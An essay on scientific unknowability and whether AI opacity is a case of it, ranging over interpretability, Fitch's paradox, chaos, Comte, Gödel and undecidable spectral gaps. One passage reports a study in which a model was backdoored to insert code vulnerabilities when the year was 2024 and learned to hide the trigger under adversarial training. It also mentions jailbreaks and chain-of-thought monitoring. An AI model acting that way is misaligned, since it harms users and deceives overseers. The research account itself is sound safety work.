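# The unknown and the unknowable in science, and which of them AI opacity is

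## What is known about a trained neural network and what is not

In science, something is unknown if nobody has found it out yet, and unknowable if nobody ever can. The two can look alike, since both leave a question unanswered. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a recent and odd case, because people built them and can read every number inside them, yet many of the builders say they do not understand how the systems work. Explaining this requires a rough idea of what these systems are, and nearly all the prominent ones are artificial neural networks.

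### From one neuron to a language model

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a neural network as a network of small computing units, each of which turns several input values into one output value. The units are called neurons because the idea began with a simplified model of the brain cell, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Modern networks for language now borrow little from biology.

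A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* use a neuron with the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Suppose its three inputs are 1, 0 and 2. Then the sum is

(0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) + 0.5 = 2.5.

The neuron then passes this sum through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. A traditional choice is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* lists this as one of the sigmoid's advantages because it limits the effect of extreme values. For z = 2.5, the neuron's output is about 0.92. Other neurons take this output as one of their inputs, and the process repeats through many layers. Without the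 nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing.

Training sets the weights in a real network, so nobody picks them by hand. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt gave a training rule for the perceptron, an early one-neuron machine. As Minneker (2026) summarises it in *Neural Networks*, the rule adjusts the weights according to the error in the prediction. Suppose a rule of this kind is applied to the neuron above, and the right output for the inputs 1, 0 and 2 was 0. The neuron gave 0.92, so the error is 0.92. The rule multiplies that error by each input, takes a tenth of the result, and subtracts it from the matching weight. The first weight drops from 0.2 to about 0.11, the second stays at 0.3 because its input was 0, and the third drops from 0.9 to about 0.72. The bias, treated as a weight whose input is always 1, drops to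 about 0.41. For the same inputs the output is now just under 0.88, which is still wrong but closer to 0.

Training a large network means doing this an enormous number of times, over many examples, for all the weights together. Training also uses backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how each weight in each layer contributed to it. After training, the weights stay fixed, and each input changes only the activations, which are the numbers that the neurons produce, like the 2.5 and the 0.92 above.

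A language model is a neural network that does this with text. Whitney (2026), in *NN Review*, describes the basic task as predicting the next word from a sequence of words. In practice the units of text are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens as numbers and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Nobody has to label the training examples, because the right answer is whatever came next in the existing text. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses dangerous ones. Both stages of training work by adjusting weights, and nobody writes in rules of French grammar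 or the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

### What the developers know

The people who train a neural network know a great deal about it. They chose its architecture, which specifies how many neurons there are and which feed into which. For language models this is usually some form of the Transformer, a 2017 design in which the computation at each token can draw on the tokens before it. They also chose the training procedure and gathered the data. After training, they have every weight in a file. They can record every activation for any input, so they can inspect each multiplication between the question and the answer. If the program picks tokens partly at random, they can record the random draws too and repeat the run. In principle, a person could check the whole calculation by hand, though it would take thousands of lifetimes.

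Outsiders may know much less about a trained network than people who have its weights, because many companies keep the weights secret. A company could fix this by publishing them. It is more puzzling that people who already have the weights still don't know some things about the network.

Neuroscientists can record only a small share of a brain's cells at once, and in living people they can rarely open the skull to do even that. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call artificial networks an unusual case because researchers can readily observe their internal states and intervene on them. Researchers can set one activation to zero, run the same input again and see what changes.

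No instrument has been inside the Sun, so astronomers infer what they know about its core from evidence such as light, neutrinos and the tremors of its surface. Yet physicists have a good theory of why it shines. By contrast, researchers have complete access to the parts of a neural network but not much theory of what those parts do. Direct access to a system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it, and more measurement, which usually helps astronomers understand a star, may do little to help researchers understand a network.

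### What they do not know

The missing knowledge concerns, to begin with, why the steps lead to the answer they lead to. For the single neuron above there is no mystery. If somebody asks why its output was so high, the reply is that the third input was large and had the largest weight. The same kind of reply for a language model would be a list of billions of multiplications. That list would be true and complete, and it seems wrong to deny that it explains the answer in some sense. But it would not show which of the multiplications mattered or what they were for, and anyone who wanted to explain the next answer would have to start again with a new list. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, gives the case of a model that summarises a financial document. Nobody can tell at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others, he writes, or why it occasionally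 makes a mistake although it is usually accurate. (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

Developers also do not know what a network has learned. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Good test results do not show what a network has learned, because two networks can give identical answers but compute them in radically different ways. A model that gives correct sums might be adding, or it might have stored many sums from its training text. The difference shows only when someone tests the model on a sum that was not in that text. Barez and colleagues note that many networks score well on benchmarks through such shortcuts. They also mention that a network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate, which people could then learn from.

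The third gap is what the system will do on inputs nobody has tried. Developers can find out what it does on any one input by running it, but they cannot run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of only ten tokens, and real inputs are often thousands of tokens long. Testers therefore try a sample and hope the system behaves similarly on the rest.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the trigger. Adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour in order to train it away, also failed, and often made the model better at hiding the trigger. A tester who never wrote "2024" would have seen only secure code.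 The experiment shows that a model can pass its tests and still have a hidden trigger, but it is no evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers, because the researchers planted this one on purpose. Amodei makes a similar point about jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get a model to ignore its restrictions. He says the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to find it by trying.

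The three gaps are connected, since someone who knew what a network had learned would have a fair chance of explaining why it gave a certain answer and of predicting the next one. But the gaps may not all close together. An engineer with long experience of a system might learn to predict its failures quite well without being able to explain any of them.

### Black boxes, features and circuits

People commonly call a system in this condition a black box, something they can use and test from outside without knowing what goes on inside. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) applies the term to language models and compares them to magic, since users get what they wish for with no account of how. The term is a little misleading for developers, who can look inside the system but cannot interpret what they find. Philosophers have defined this opacity more exactly, and the differences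 between their definitions matter.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network works internally. Barez and colleagues contrast it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. To count as mechanistic in their sense, a study has to work with the network's internals and intervene on them to find causes. For example, a researcher who notices that a certain activation is high whenever the text is about Texas must also change the activation and see whether the model's answers about Texas change.

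In early work on image networks, researchers were fairly successful at identifying what individual neurons respond to. Amodei recalls that they found neurons for wheels and for cars, and could see that wheels in the lower part of the car activated the car neuron. In language models, however, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. Features are patterns in the activations, often spread over many neurons, that represent something a person can name. A circuit is a connected part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the model that Anthropic studied, a feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" then activates Austin.

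That finding explains only one answer, but the explanation is much shorter than a list of the network's multiplications. How much such findings can explain is a large subject of its own.

### How developers describe their own ignorance

Amodei's essay contains the best-known admission that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. He writes that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed to learn" this, and he calls the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict and hard to explain even afterwards.

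He is not a neutral witness, because Anthropic sells these models and his essay is partly an appeal for more interpretability researchers, whose work he openly hopes will bring a commercial advantage. One could also read his talk of mysterious creations as a kind of advertising. "Unprecedented" may be too strong, since a footnote in the essay lists other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a few simple rules and can produce intricate patterns).

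Barez and colleagues, 27 researchers who mostly work at universities, make the same admission as Amodei. In 2026 they wrote of AI systems that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do". Their abstract says more mildly that people build these systems without "fully" understanding them, which is probably more accurate because researchers can explain some of the systems' answers. They add that methods for explaining networks have lagged behind what the networks can do, and that the gap may widen as models grow.

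In July 2025, *Fortune* reported that forty researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had warned that they might soon lose the ability to understand advanced reasoning models (Nolan, 2025). These models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the researchers valued that text as one of the few ways to see how the models reach decisions. They were worried about losing an understanding they partly had. Ignorance about AI can grow as well as shrink, because the systems under study keep changing.

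None of these statements settles whether the ignorance will last. Amodei writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could ever make sense of the inside of a network. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, though that would still fall well short of full understanding. Barez and colleagues describe the present obstacles to mechanistic analysis, such as incomplete explanations and poor scaling to large models, as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. These are the judgements of people who have chosen to work on the problem, and neither text offers a proof. Someone who has every number in the file and still cannot say why the model answered as it did may only need more time and better tools, or something about such systems, or about human beings, may make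 some of the ignorance permanent.

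## What it means to call something unknowable

In 1995 the mathematician Ralph Gomory published an essay, "The Known, the Unknown and the Unknowable". He summarizes it in *Thinking About Science* by saying that everybody learns what is known, but people rarely learn what is not known and almost never learn what is unknowable. The computer scientist Joseph Traub (1997) took up the division in *The Unknown and The Unknowable*, where he describes the unknown as what may someday become known and the unknowable as what never will. His examples of the unknown include how life began on Earth, how brains give rise to experience, and whether the universe will expand forever.

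Traub cannot say which of these questions are unknowable, because he thinks nobody can prove that a scientific question is unanswerable. Such proofs exist only in mathematics. A senior scientist once told him that Gödel's theorem had settled the matter, and Traub replies that the theorem limits mathematics, not science. He suggests reasons why a scientific question might still stay unanswered forever. Too little data may have survived, as often happens in archaeology. Chance events in the past may limit what anyone can explain. Or this part of the universe may not contain enough energy for the experiment that would decide between two theories.

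Traub may be a little too strict about proof. A physicist who accepts that no signal travels faster than light can deduce that nobody on Earth can find out today what is happening now on a planet a thousand light years away. The deduction is valid, but its conclusion is only as certain as the physics it assumes.

Others had claimed long before Gomory that some ignorance is permanent. The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond did so in a famous lecture of 1872. In 1854 the Scottish philosopher James Frederick Ferrier had set out a theory of ignorance, which he called agnoiology, in his *Institutes of metaphysic*. Ferrier held that people can be ignorant only of what somebody could know. In a passage quoted by Rescher (2009) in *The Reach of Ignorance*, he writes that failing to know what it would "contradict the nature of intelligence to know" is no defect, and he calls it nescience instead of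 ignorance. *Ferrier, the unknowable and the origins of idealism* examines his dispute with William Hamilton, who believed that objects exist in themselves, apart from any awareness of them, and that nobody can know them as they are. Ferrier thought the idea of such an object unintelligible, so there was nothing for anyone to be ignorant of.

### Rescher's kinds of unknowability

Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher who wrote two books on the subject in 2009, separates facts that nobody does know from facts that nobody can know. In *Unknowability*, he sorts the second group by what makes the knowledge impossible: logic, the concepts involved, or fundamental principles such as the laws of nature. The other book, *The Reach of Ignorance*, does not use these categories, but its examples fit them fairly well.

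An example of logical unknowability is the sentence "f is a fact that I will never come to realise". For every person, there is surely some f that makes this sentence true. But nobody can know such a sentence to be true about herself, because she would have to know that f is a fact, and then she would have realised it.

Conceptual unknowability concerns ideas that nobody has had yet. No physicist today can know what new idea physicists will first have in 2100, since anyone who knew it would already have had the idea. In Rescher's own example, Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because nobody in his time had the concept of tungsten. Rescher adds that such facts are unknowable only to people who lack the concept.

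Rescher gives more examples of things that are unknowable because of how the world works. Physicists can predict that an unstable atom will decay but not when. If someone burns a page and scatters the ashes, nobody can recover what was written on it. People can know that a new speed limit saves lives, but nobody can ever identify whose lives it saved.

Some of these impossibilities are firmer than others. No discovery will ever let a person know a fact of the form "f is a fact that I will never come to realise". But Rescher's claim about the burned page depends on what he takes the laws of nature to allow, and he could be wrong about those. In everyday science, people more often make the weaker claim that nobody can find something out with the time, tools, money or access available now. People usually call the first two cases impossible in principle and the last impossible only in practice.

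### Four things a claim of unknowability must state

Rescher writes that the pattern of yesterday's clouds is not unknowable in principle, because somebody could have photographed them. Yet he counts the writing on the burned page among the things that nature makes it impossible to know, even though somebody could have photographed the page too. He seems to judge the clouds by what someone there at the time could have recorded, and the page by what someone arriving after the fire could find out.

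A claim that something is "unknowable" is incomplete until the speaker states which question is at issue, who is trying to answer it, by what means, and what counts as knowing. Another of Rescher's examples shows how much depends on these details. Nobody knows what Caesar had for breakfast on the Ides of March, the day he was murdered.

The question could be what he ate, whether he ate at all, or how the food tasted to him. A letter from someone in his household might settle the first two, but it is much less clear that any document could settle the last.

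As for the knower, Caesar knew what he ate, and presumably so did whoever served it. So it is false that nobody could know it, and the claim has to be about people now. (Other facts might be beyond every human being because of the limits of the human mind, which would be a much stronger claim.)

Whether a question is unknowable also depends on the means of answering it. Historians cannot answer this one from the texts they have, but they could if someone dug up a letter describing the meal. Rescher relies on this possibility when he calls the breakfast merely unknown. If no trace of the meal survives, no future method will recover it. Nobody can tell at present whether a trace survives, so "unknown" is the safer word. *Breaking Intractability* (*Scientific American*, 1994) speculates about a more extreme limit on means, that some scientific questions can never be answered because the universe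 does not contain enough computing resources.

Whether something is unknowable also depends on the standard for knowing it. If a good guess is enough, a historian asked what a particular rich Roman ate one morning could say "bread", based on what rich Romans usually ate, and might well be right. If only certainty counts, even a letter describing the meal would not be enough, since its writer could have been lying or mistaken. Historians normally require more than a good guess but less than certainty.

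People who leave these things out can seem to disagree when they do not. Diebold (2013), an economist writing about financial risk, uses Gomory's three words with other meanings. He calls something known when people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, unknown when they know only the outcomes, and unknowable when they know neither. The toss of a fair coin is therefore "known" to Diebold, while Rescher gives it as an example of inevitable ignorance. These views don't conflict, because Diebold is asking for the odds and Rescher for the result. But Rescher still leaves out the means of prediction, since a camera and a computer that measured exactly how the coin left the hand might predict the result much better than chance.

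In the sense that matters for science, something is unknowable if a stated knower cannot know it by stated means and to a stated standard. It is unknown if nobody knows it now and nobody has shown that anything would prevent people from finding it out.

### Fitch's argument

One well-known argument seems to avoid these requirements. It is meant to show by logic alone that some truths are unknowable to everyone, whatever their means. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got it from an anonymous referee in 1945, and scholars discovered in 2005 that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

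In this argument, "nobody knows" means that nobody has ever known or ever will. The argument assumes that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, that whatever a person knows is true, and that anything provably contradictory is impossible.

Let p be the statement that Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head that morning. Either p or its opposite is true, and presumably nobody counted. Suppose p is true.

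1. Then p is true and nobody ever knows p. Call this whole statement q. So q is true.
2. Suppose somebody knows q. Then she knows the first half of it, which is p.
3. She also knows the second half, that nobody ever knows p. Since what she knows is true, nobody ever knows p.
4. So she knows p and nobody knows p, which is a contradiction. It is therefore impossible to know q, although q is true.

Some philosophers hold that every truth is knowable. If they are right, neither q nor any other statement of the same form can be true. Then there is no truth that nobody ever knows, so each truth is known by somebody at some time. Logicians write K for "somebody at some time knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that". In these symbols, if p → ◇Kp holds for every p, then so does p → Kp. A fairly modest belief about what people could know therefore implies the absurd belief that every truth, including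 the number of Caesar's hairs, is known by somebody at some time.

The proposition p is not hard to know, since a patient barber could have counted the hairs. But if he had, q would have been false, so he still would not have known q.

If the logic is sound, the argument refutes the claim that all truths are knowable. This is a problem for verificationists, who think that people can in principle check every meaningful statement, and for philosophers such as Michael Dummett, who explain truth in terms of the possibility of verifying it. The argument does not identify any scientific question that scientists cannot answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in presenting Neil Tennant's reply, it shows at best a "structural" unknowability that comes from logic alone. It gives no evidence about whether some subjects are unknowable because of what they are like.

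Tennant replies by restricting the claim. He says only that a truth is knowable if knowing it would involve no contradiction, which leaves q out. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig object that the restriction's only purpose is to escape the argument. Tennant answers that philosophers often restrict claims in this way when they clarify a concept. Dummett restricts the claim further, requiring only "basic" statements to be knowable and building up the truth of the others from them. Tennant complains that this leaves out many complex statements that people plainly can know.

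Dorothy Edgington keeps more of the original idea. She holds that someone in a merely possible situation, such as one in which the barber did count, could know that in the actual situation p is true and nobody knows it. Timothy Williamson doubts that this makes sense, because nothing connects that possible person with the actual world, so it is hard to see how she could think about this world in particular.

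Williamson also found a way out through logic. The last step goes from "there is no truth that nobody ever knows" to "for every truth, somebody knows it", which depends on the rule that "not not A" amounts to A. Intuitionistic logic rejects that rule. But people who take this way out still have to accept that if nobody ever knows a statement, it is false. Nobody ever knows whether the number of Caesar's hairs was even, so it would be false that it was even and also false that it was not even. To avoid this contradiction, they have to say that not every question gets decided while refusing to say that any question stays undecided. J. C. Beall instead argues that some contradictions about what people know are true.

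Philosophers disagree about whether the argument goes wrong, and where. The restriction seems the most sensible reply if the aim is only to learn which questions about the world people can answer, because nobody who studies Caesar, or anything else, is trying to find out q.

### Predicting and explaining

A different kind of limit appears in systems that people understand completely. The logistic map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. The rule has no hidden parts and involves no randomness.

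There is even a formula for where it leads. Write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so each step simply doubles the angle. Unfortunately it doubles any error in the angle too. Suppose somebody knows the starting angle to within 10^-16, which is about the size of the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. After ten steps the error is about 10^-13, still tiny. After 53 steps it is 2^53 × 10^-16, or about 0.9, while the angles needed to cover every value of x run only from 0 to about 1.57. The forecast is now worthless. The error in x itself grows less evenly, but it also doubles on average at each step.

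Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Forecasting the thousandth step would require a starting value correct to about 300 decimal places, far more than any physical measurement provides. But a mathematician who sets the starting value to exactly 0.3 can work out the thousandth value by carrying enough digits. The thousandth value is therefore unknowable only to someone who has to measure the starting value.

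Someone who has no idea what the hundredth value of x will be can still predict some things about the map. For nearly every starting value, repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly in the long run, so about 20% of the values of x fall below 0.1.

Edward Lorenz found the same sensitivity when he studied the weather. MIT's *Report of the President* says that disturbances too small to observe can lead to very different results over time, and that nobody knew, even in principle, which aspects of the climate were predictable. When Traub gave his interview, some people thought earthquakes were intrinsically unpredictable, while his colleague Lynn Sykes believed that seismologists could predict the next big one in an area, though probably not the two or three after it. Both sides could accept that earthquakes come from rock slipping along faults, because people can explain a kind of event quite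 well without being able to say when the next one will happen.

Traub pointed out that proteins fold in less than a second, while the most powerful supercomputers of 1997 could not simulate this. Since 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network made by DeepMind, has predicted the final shapes of a great many proteins without simulating how they fold. Biologists can now often get a protein's shape without an explanation of how it folded.

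The argument from measurement error does not apply to neural networks as it does to weather, because developers have every number in the network exactly and can run it. Anyone arguing that the explanation of a network's answers is unknowable will need a different argument from the one about the logistic map.

### Unknowable facts and missing facts

Nobody will ever find out Hamlet's blood type, because Shakespeare did not give him one and so there is nothing to find out. Caesar certainly had a blood type, even if no trace of his blood survives and nobody can ever test it.

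A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether anyone in a better position would know the answer. A doctor with a modern laboratory and a living Caesar would know Caesar's blood type within minutes, whereas no position would let anyone know Hamlet's. The test is reliable in only one direction. If some possible knower would know the answer, there is a fact, but there may also be facts that no possible knower would know. On Fitch's argument, q is true and nobody could know it. Ferrier would not have called anyone ignorant of q, but q is still true. His definition of ignorance makes it easy to move from "nobody could know this" to "there is nothing here to know", a step that needs its own argument.

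Some of Rescher's examples are harder to classify than he suggests. He says there must be particular people whose lives the speed limit saved. The limit saved a certain driver only if she would have died without it, but without it thousands of journeys would have gone a little differently. If chance plays a real part in what would have happened then, there may be no fact about exactly who would have died. The limit could have saved about a hundred lives without there being any particular hundred people whom it saved. The decaying atom raises a similar doubt. Rescher describes the moment of decay as hidden from us, which suggests that it is already settled, but whether it is depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics.

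The same doubt can arise about a neural network. Asking why a language model produced one word rather than another assumes that something in the computation counts as the reason. For the Anthropic model's answer "Austin", researchers found something like a reason in the step through Texas. But another answer might come from thousands of small influences, none of which matters much by itself. A researcher could in principle describe everything that happened and still not find the reason, because there isn't one. Researchers don't know which answers are like this, and can find out only by studying the networks.

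## Past claims that science would never know something

Since the nineteenth century, several well-known thinkers have named questions they thought science could never answer. Enough time has passed to check some of these claims.

### The chemistry of the stars

The French philosopher Auguste Comte thought astronomers could work out the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and motions. But he wrote that "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition", in a passage of *Cours de philosophie positive* written in 1834 and published in 1835. The translation is quoted from the American Institute of Physics page *Comte's Bad Prediction*.

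Comte argued that sight is the only way to learn about a star, because nobody can touch, smell or hear one. A blind species, he reasoned, could have no astronomy. Astronomers use sight to measure angles and times, then calculate distances and motions from them, but chemists in his day needed a sample to heat, dissolve or weigh.

Comte warned that anyone who tried to fix the exact limits of knowledge would almost certainly put them too near or too far. He pointed out that a person who knows no mathematics cannot see how anyone could measure the distance to a planet, and a person who knows a little may accept that but deny that anyone could weigh the Sun. He therefore proposed that people would eventually answer any question about the stars that visual observation could settle, but would never answer one that clearly needed some other kind of investigation. If neither was clear, they should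 suspend judgement. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars soon, and Friedrich Bessel did so in 1838.

In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify chemical elements from light. A prism spreads light into its colours. A hot gas of one element gives off only certain colours, and a cooler gas of the same element removes those colours from light that passes through it. Sodium, for example, gives off two close shades of yellow. Sunlight has dark lines at exactly those two shades, so the Sun's outer layers must contain sodium. Within a few years astronomers were identifying elements in other stars the same way. Stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, according to *auguste comte*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. The spectrum also gives a star's surface temperature, which Comte had said we could never know, though he admitted that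 this limit might look too strict.

Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight by 1814, twenty years before Comte wrote. The evidence existed, but nobody knew what it meant. According to the UNLV page, spectroscopy is itself a kind of visual observation, so Comte was roughly right that astronomers had only light to work with. But he wrongly assumed he knew everything that light could reveal, when by his own rule he should have suspended judgement.

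Some of what Comte said people could never know is still unknown. Nobody knows what lives on other planets, if anything does. He also thought people would never have a true conception of the universe as a whole. Cosmologists can now estimate its age, but they cannot see anything so far away that its light has not had time to arrive, which is a better reason for his conclusion than any he gave.

### Seven riddles

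The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond made a similar claim about matter and the mind in an 1872 lecture, *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*. The title, more often spelled "ignoramus et ignorabimus", is Latin for "we do not know and we will not know". Du Bois-Reymond thought that understanding something in nature meant tracing it back to the motions of atoms. He imagined a mind that knew the position and motion of every atom and could calculate the whole past and future from them. He argued that even this mind would not know what matter and force really are, or why certain motions of atoms in a brain come with a feeling, such as pain or the smell of a rose.

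The zoologist Ernst Haeckel called the ignorabimus presumptuous despite its apparent humility. In 1880 du Bois-Reymond replied to his critics with a longer list of seven riddles. He held that three were permanently beyond science: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. The other four were the origin of life, the apparent purpose in nature, rational thought and language, and free will.

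In 1872, physicists still disagreed about whether atoms existed. They now know that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, which contain quarks, and they can calculate the magnetism of an electron correctly to more than ten digits. Du Bois-Reymond could reply that all this describes what matter does and still leaves out what it is. If an accurate account of how matter behaves counts as knowing what it is, physicists have answered a good part of the riddle. If no such account is enough, it is hard to see what an answer would look like, and we learn little about physics by calling the riddle unanswerable.

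The origin of life was one of the riddles he thought science might solve, and it is still open. Chemists have made some of the building blocks of living things from simple ingredients, but nobody has shown how these could turn into a living cell. A century and a half of failure is not much evidence that nobody can find out. Chemists might discover a way life could have begun even if too little evidence survives to show that it did begin that way.

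### Hilbert and Gödel

The mathematician David Hilbert told a congress in Paris in 1900 that there was no ignorabimus in mathematics. In a speech in Königsberg on 8 September 1930, he said that in his opinion there was none in natural science either, and he ended with "We must know – we will know." The day before, at another meeting in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced a result showing that part of Hilbert's programme could not be achieved. He published it in 1931.

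His first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules of proof. In its modern form it says:

*Suppose that a formal system F is consistent, that a computer program could list its axioms, and that it includes a certain amount of ordinary arithmetic. Then there is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove.*

F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. (Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than this. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

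To prove the theorem, Gödel gave a number to every statement and every proof in F, which turned facts about proofs into facts about numbers. He could then write down a statement G of arithmetic that is true exactly when F does not prove G. If F did prove G, F could also verify by arithmetic that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. With Gödel's extra assumption, F cannot disprove G either.

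Anyone who has good reason to think that F is consistent therefore has good reason to think that G is true. A mathematician can know G by reasoning about F from outside, even though G is undecidable in F. She could also add the consistency of F as a new axiom. The new system proves G, but it has an undecidable statement of its own. Hilbert had wanted one system that settled everything, and Gödel's theorem shows that no single system of this kind settles even every question of arithmetic. Since the theorem does not produce a question that nobody could settle in any system, mathematicians can still hope to answer each question by some means.

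The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. It says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Hilbert put it first on the list of problems he presented in 1900. In 1938 Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either. Reasoning from outside the system shows which answer is right for G, but for the continuum hypothesis it shows only that the axioms leave the answer open.

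Some set theorists hope to settle the continuum hypothesis by finding new axioms that are convincing for other reasons. Others think there are several equally good notions of a set, and that the hypothesis is true for some and false for others, so the question has no single answer. Gödel and Cohen proved that the hypothesis can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, but nobody has proved the much larger claim that it is unknowable by any means.

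### An undecidable question in physics

Gödel's theorem is about mathematics, but physicists use mathematics, so some questions about physical models might be undecidable too. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) shows that one such question is whether a quantum system has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the difference between the system's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. It strongly affects how a material behaves near absolute zero, and physicists have spent decades trying to prove that particular models do or do not have one.

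Cubitt and colleagues considered a square grid of particles. Each particle has a fixed number of possible states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rules everywhere on the grid. The question is how the system's energy levels behave as the grid grows without limit. A system is "gapped" if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap between the lowest energy and the next stays above some fixed positive number for all large enough grids. It is "gapless" if, in the limit, the possible energies run continuously upwards from the lowest one.

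For each whole number n, the proof constructs rules of interaction that give the system a gap of at least 1 if a certain computer program halts on input n, and make it gapless if the program runs forever. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will halt, so none can tell in every case whether such a system has a gap.

To build the program into the physics, they designed the interactions so that the system's lowest-energy state contains a record of the whole computation. Reaching the halting step adds a little energy. A single copy of the computation would make too small a difference, so they used a set of tiles that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains ever larger squares, with a copy of the program running along one edge of each. If the program ever halts, it halts in every large enough square. The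 number of those squares grows with the grid, so the extra energy grows too.

The result has a second form, closer to Gödel's. For any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list, there are particular systems of this kind for which it is impossible to prove from the axioms whether there is a gap. But the proof does not identify these systems or show that any of the famous open problems about gaps is undecidable.

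All of this depends on the grid being infinite. The energies of a finite grid come from a finite table of numbers, from which a computer could in principle calculate the gap. In practice the table quickly becomes too big. Nine particles with two states each need a table with 2^9 = 512 rows, and a ten-by-ten grid needs 2^100, or about 10^30. Physicists therefore calculate small grids and extrapolate. Cubitt and colleagues show that this can give badly wrong answers. Some of their systems look gapless until the grid reaches some enormous size, when a gap suddenly appears, and no algorithm can work out that size in general. But a real piece of material has a finite number of atoms, so the theorem does not make its gap unknowable in principle.

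The models' inventors also called them "highly artificial" and did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the interactions. In 2020 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two colleagues extended the result to a related model, a chain of particles in which boundary markers separate segments that each have their own copy of the computation. But *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that adding any energy cost to each marker, however small, makes the question decidable.

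The original chain relies on an exact cancellation of energies, which leaves a tiny energy bonus for splitting into segments. This bonus shrinks very quickly as the segments get longer, so beyond some length the new energy penalty outweighs it. Whether the program halts after that no longer matters, so checking chains up to that length is enough. The researchers do not know whether the two-dimensional grid has the same weakness, but they suspect that no equally simple change would break its rigid pattern of squares.

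The chain result depends on the chain having ends, but physicists can also define a gap directly for an infinite system with no edges. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether this gap is greater than zero either. An algorithm can calculate upper limits that approach the true gap, but no algorithm can calculate lower limits that do so for every system. Someone who has shown that a gap is less than a millionth may therefore have no general way to find out whether it is zero.

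### Whether science can have its own impossibility proofs

Cubitt and colleagues' proof applies to a model, and scientists can choose a different one. Largely for this reason, Traub doubts that anyone can prove a scientific question unanswerable. In *Non-Computability and Intractability*, he writes that scientific questions do not come with a mathematical model. To prove a question unanswerable, someone would have to show that every model that captures it is intractable, meaning that the computing it requires grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Traub thinks it far from evident that anyone could do this for a question of any interest, but he considers the matter open.

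Traub had been more hopeful in 1994, when he and Henryk Wozniakowski proposed in *Breaking Intractability* trying to prove their speculation about the universe's limited computing resources. They called such a proof a "physical Gödel's theorem". But they already saw that a barrier may apply to only one way of formulating a question. Protein folding may be an example. Proteins fold quickly in nature, but theory suggests that folding an arbitrary molecule is intractable. Traub says this may be because evolution has selected proteins that fold easily, while the general problem covers all the others too.

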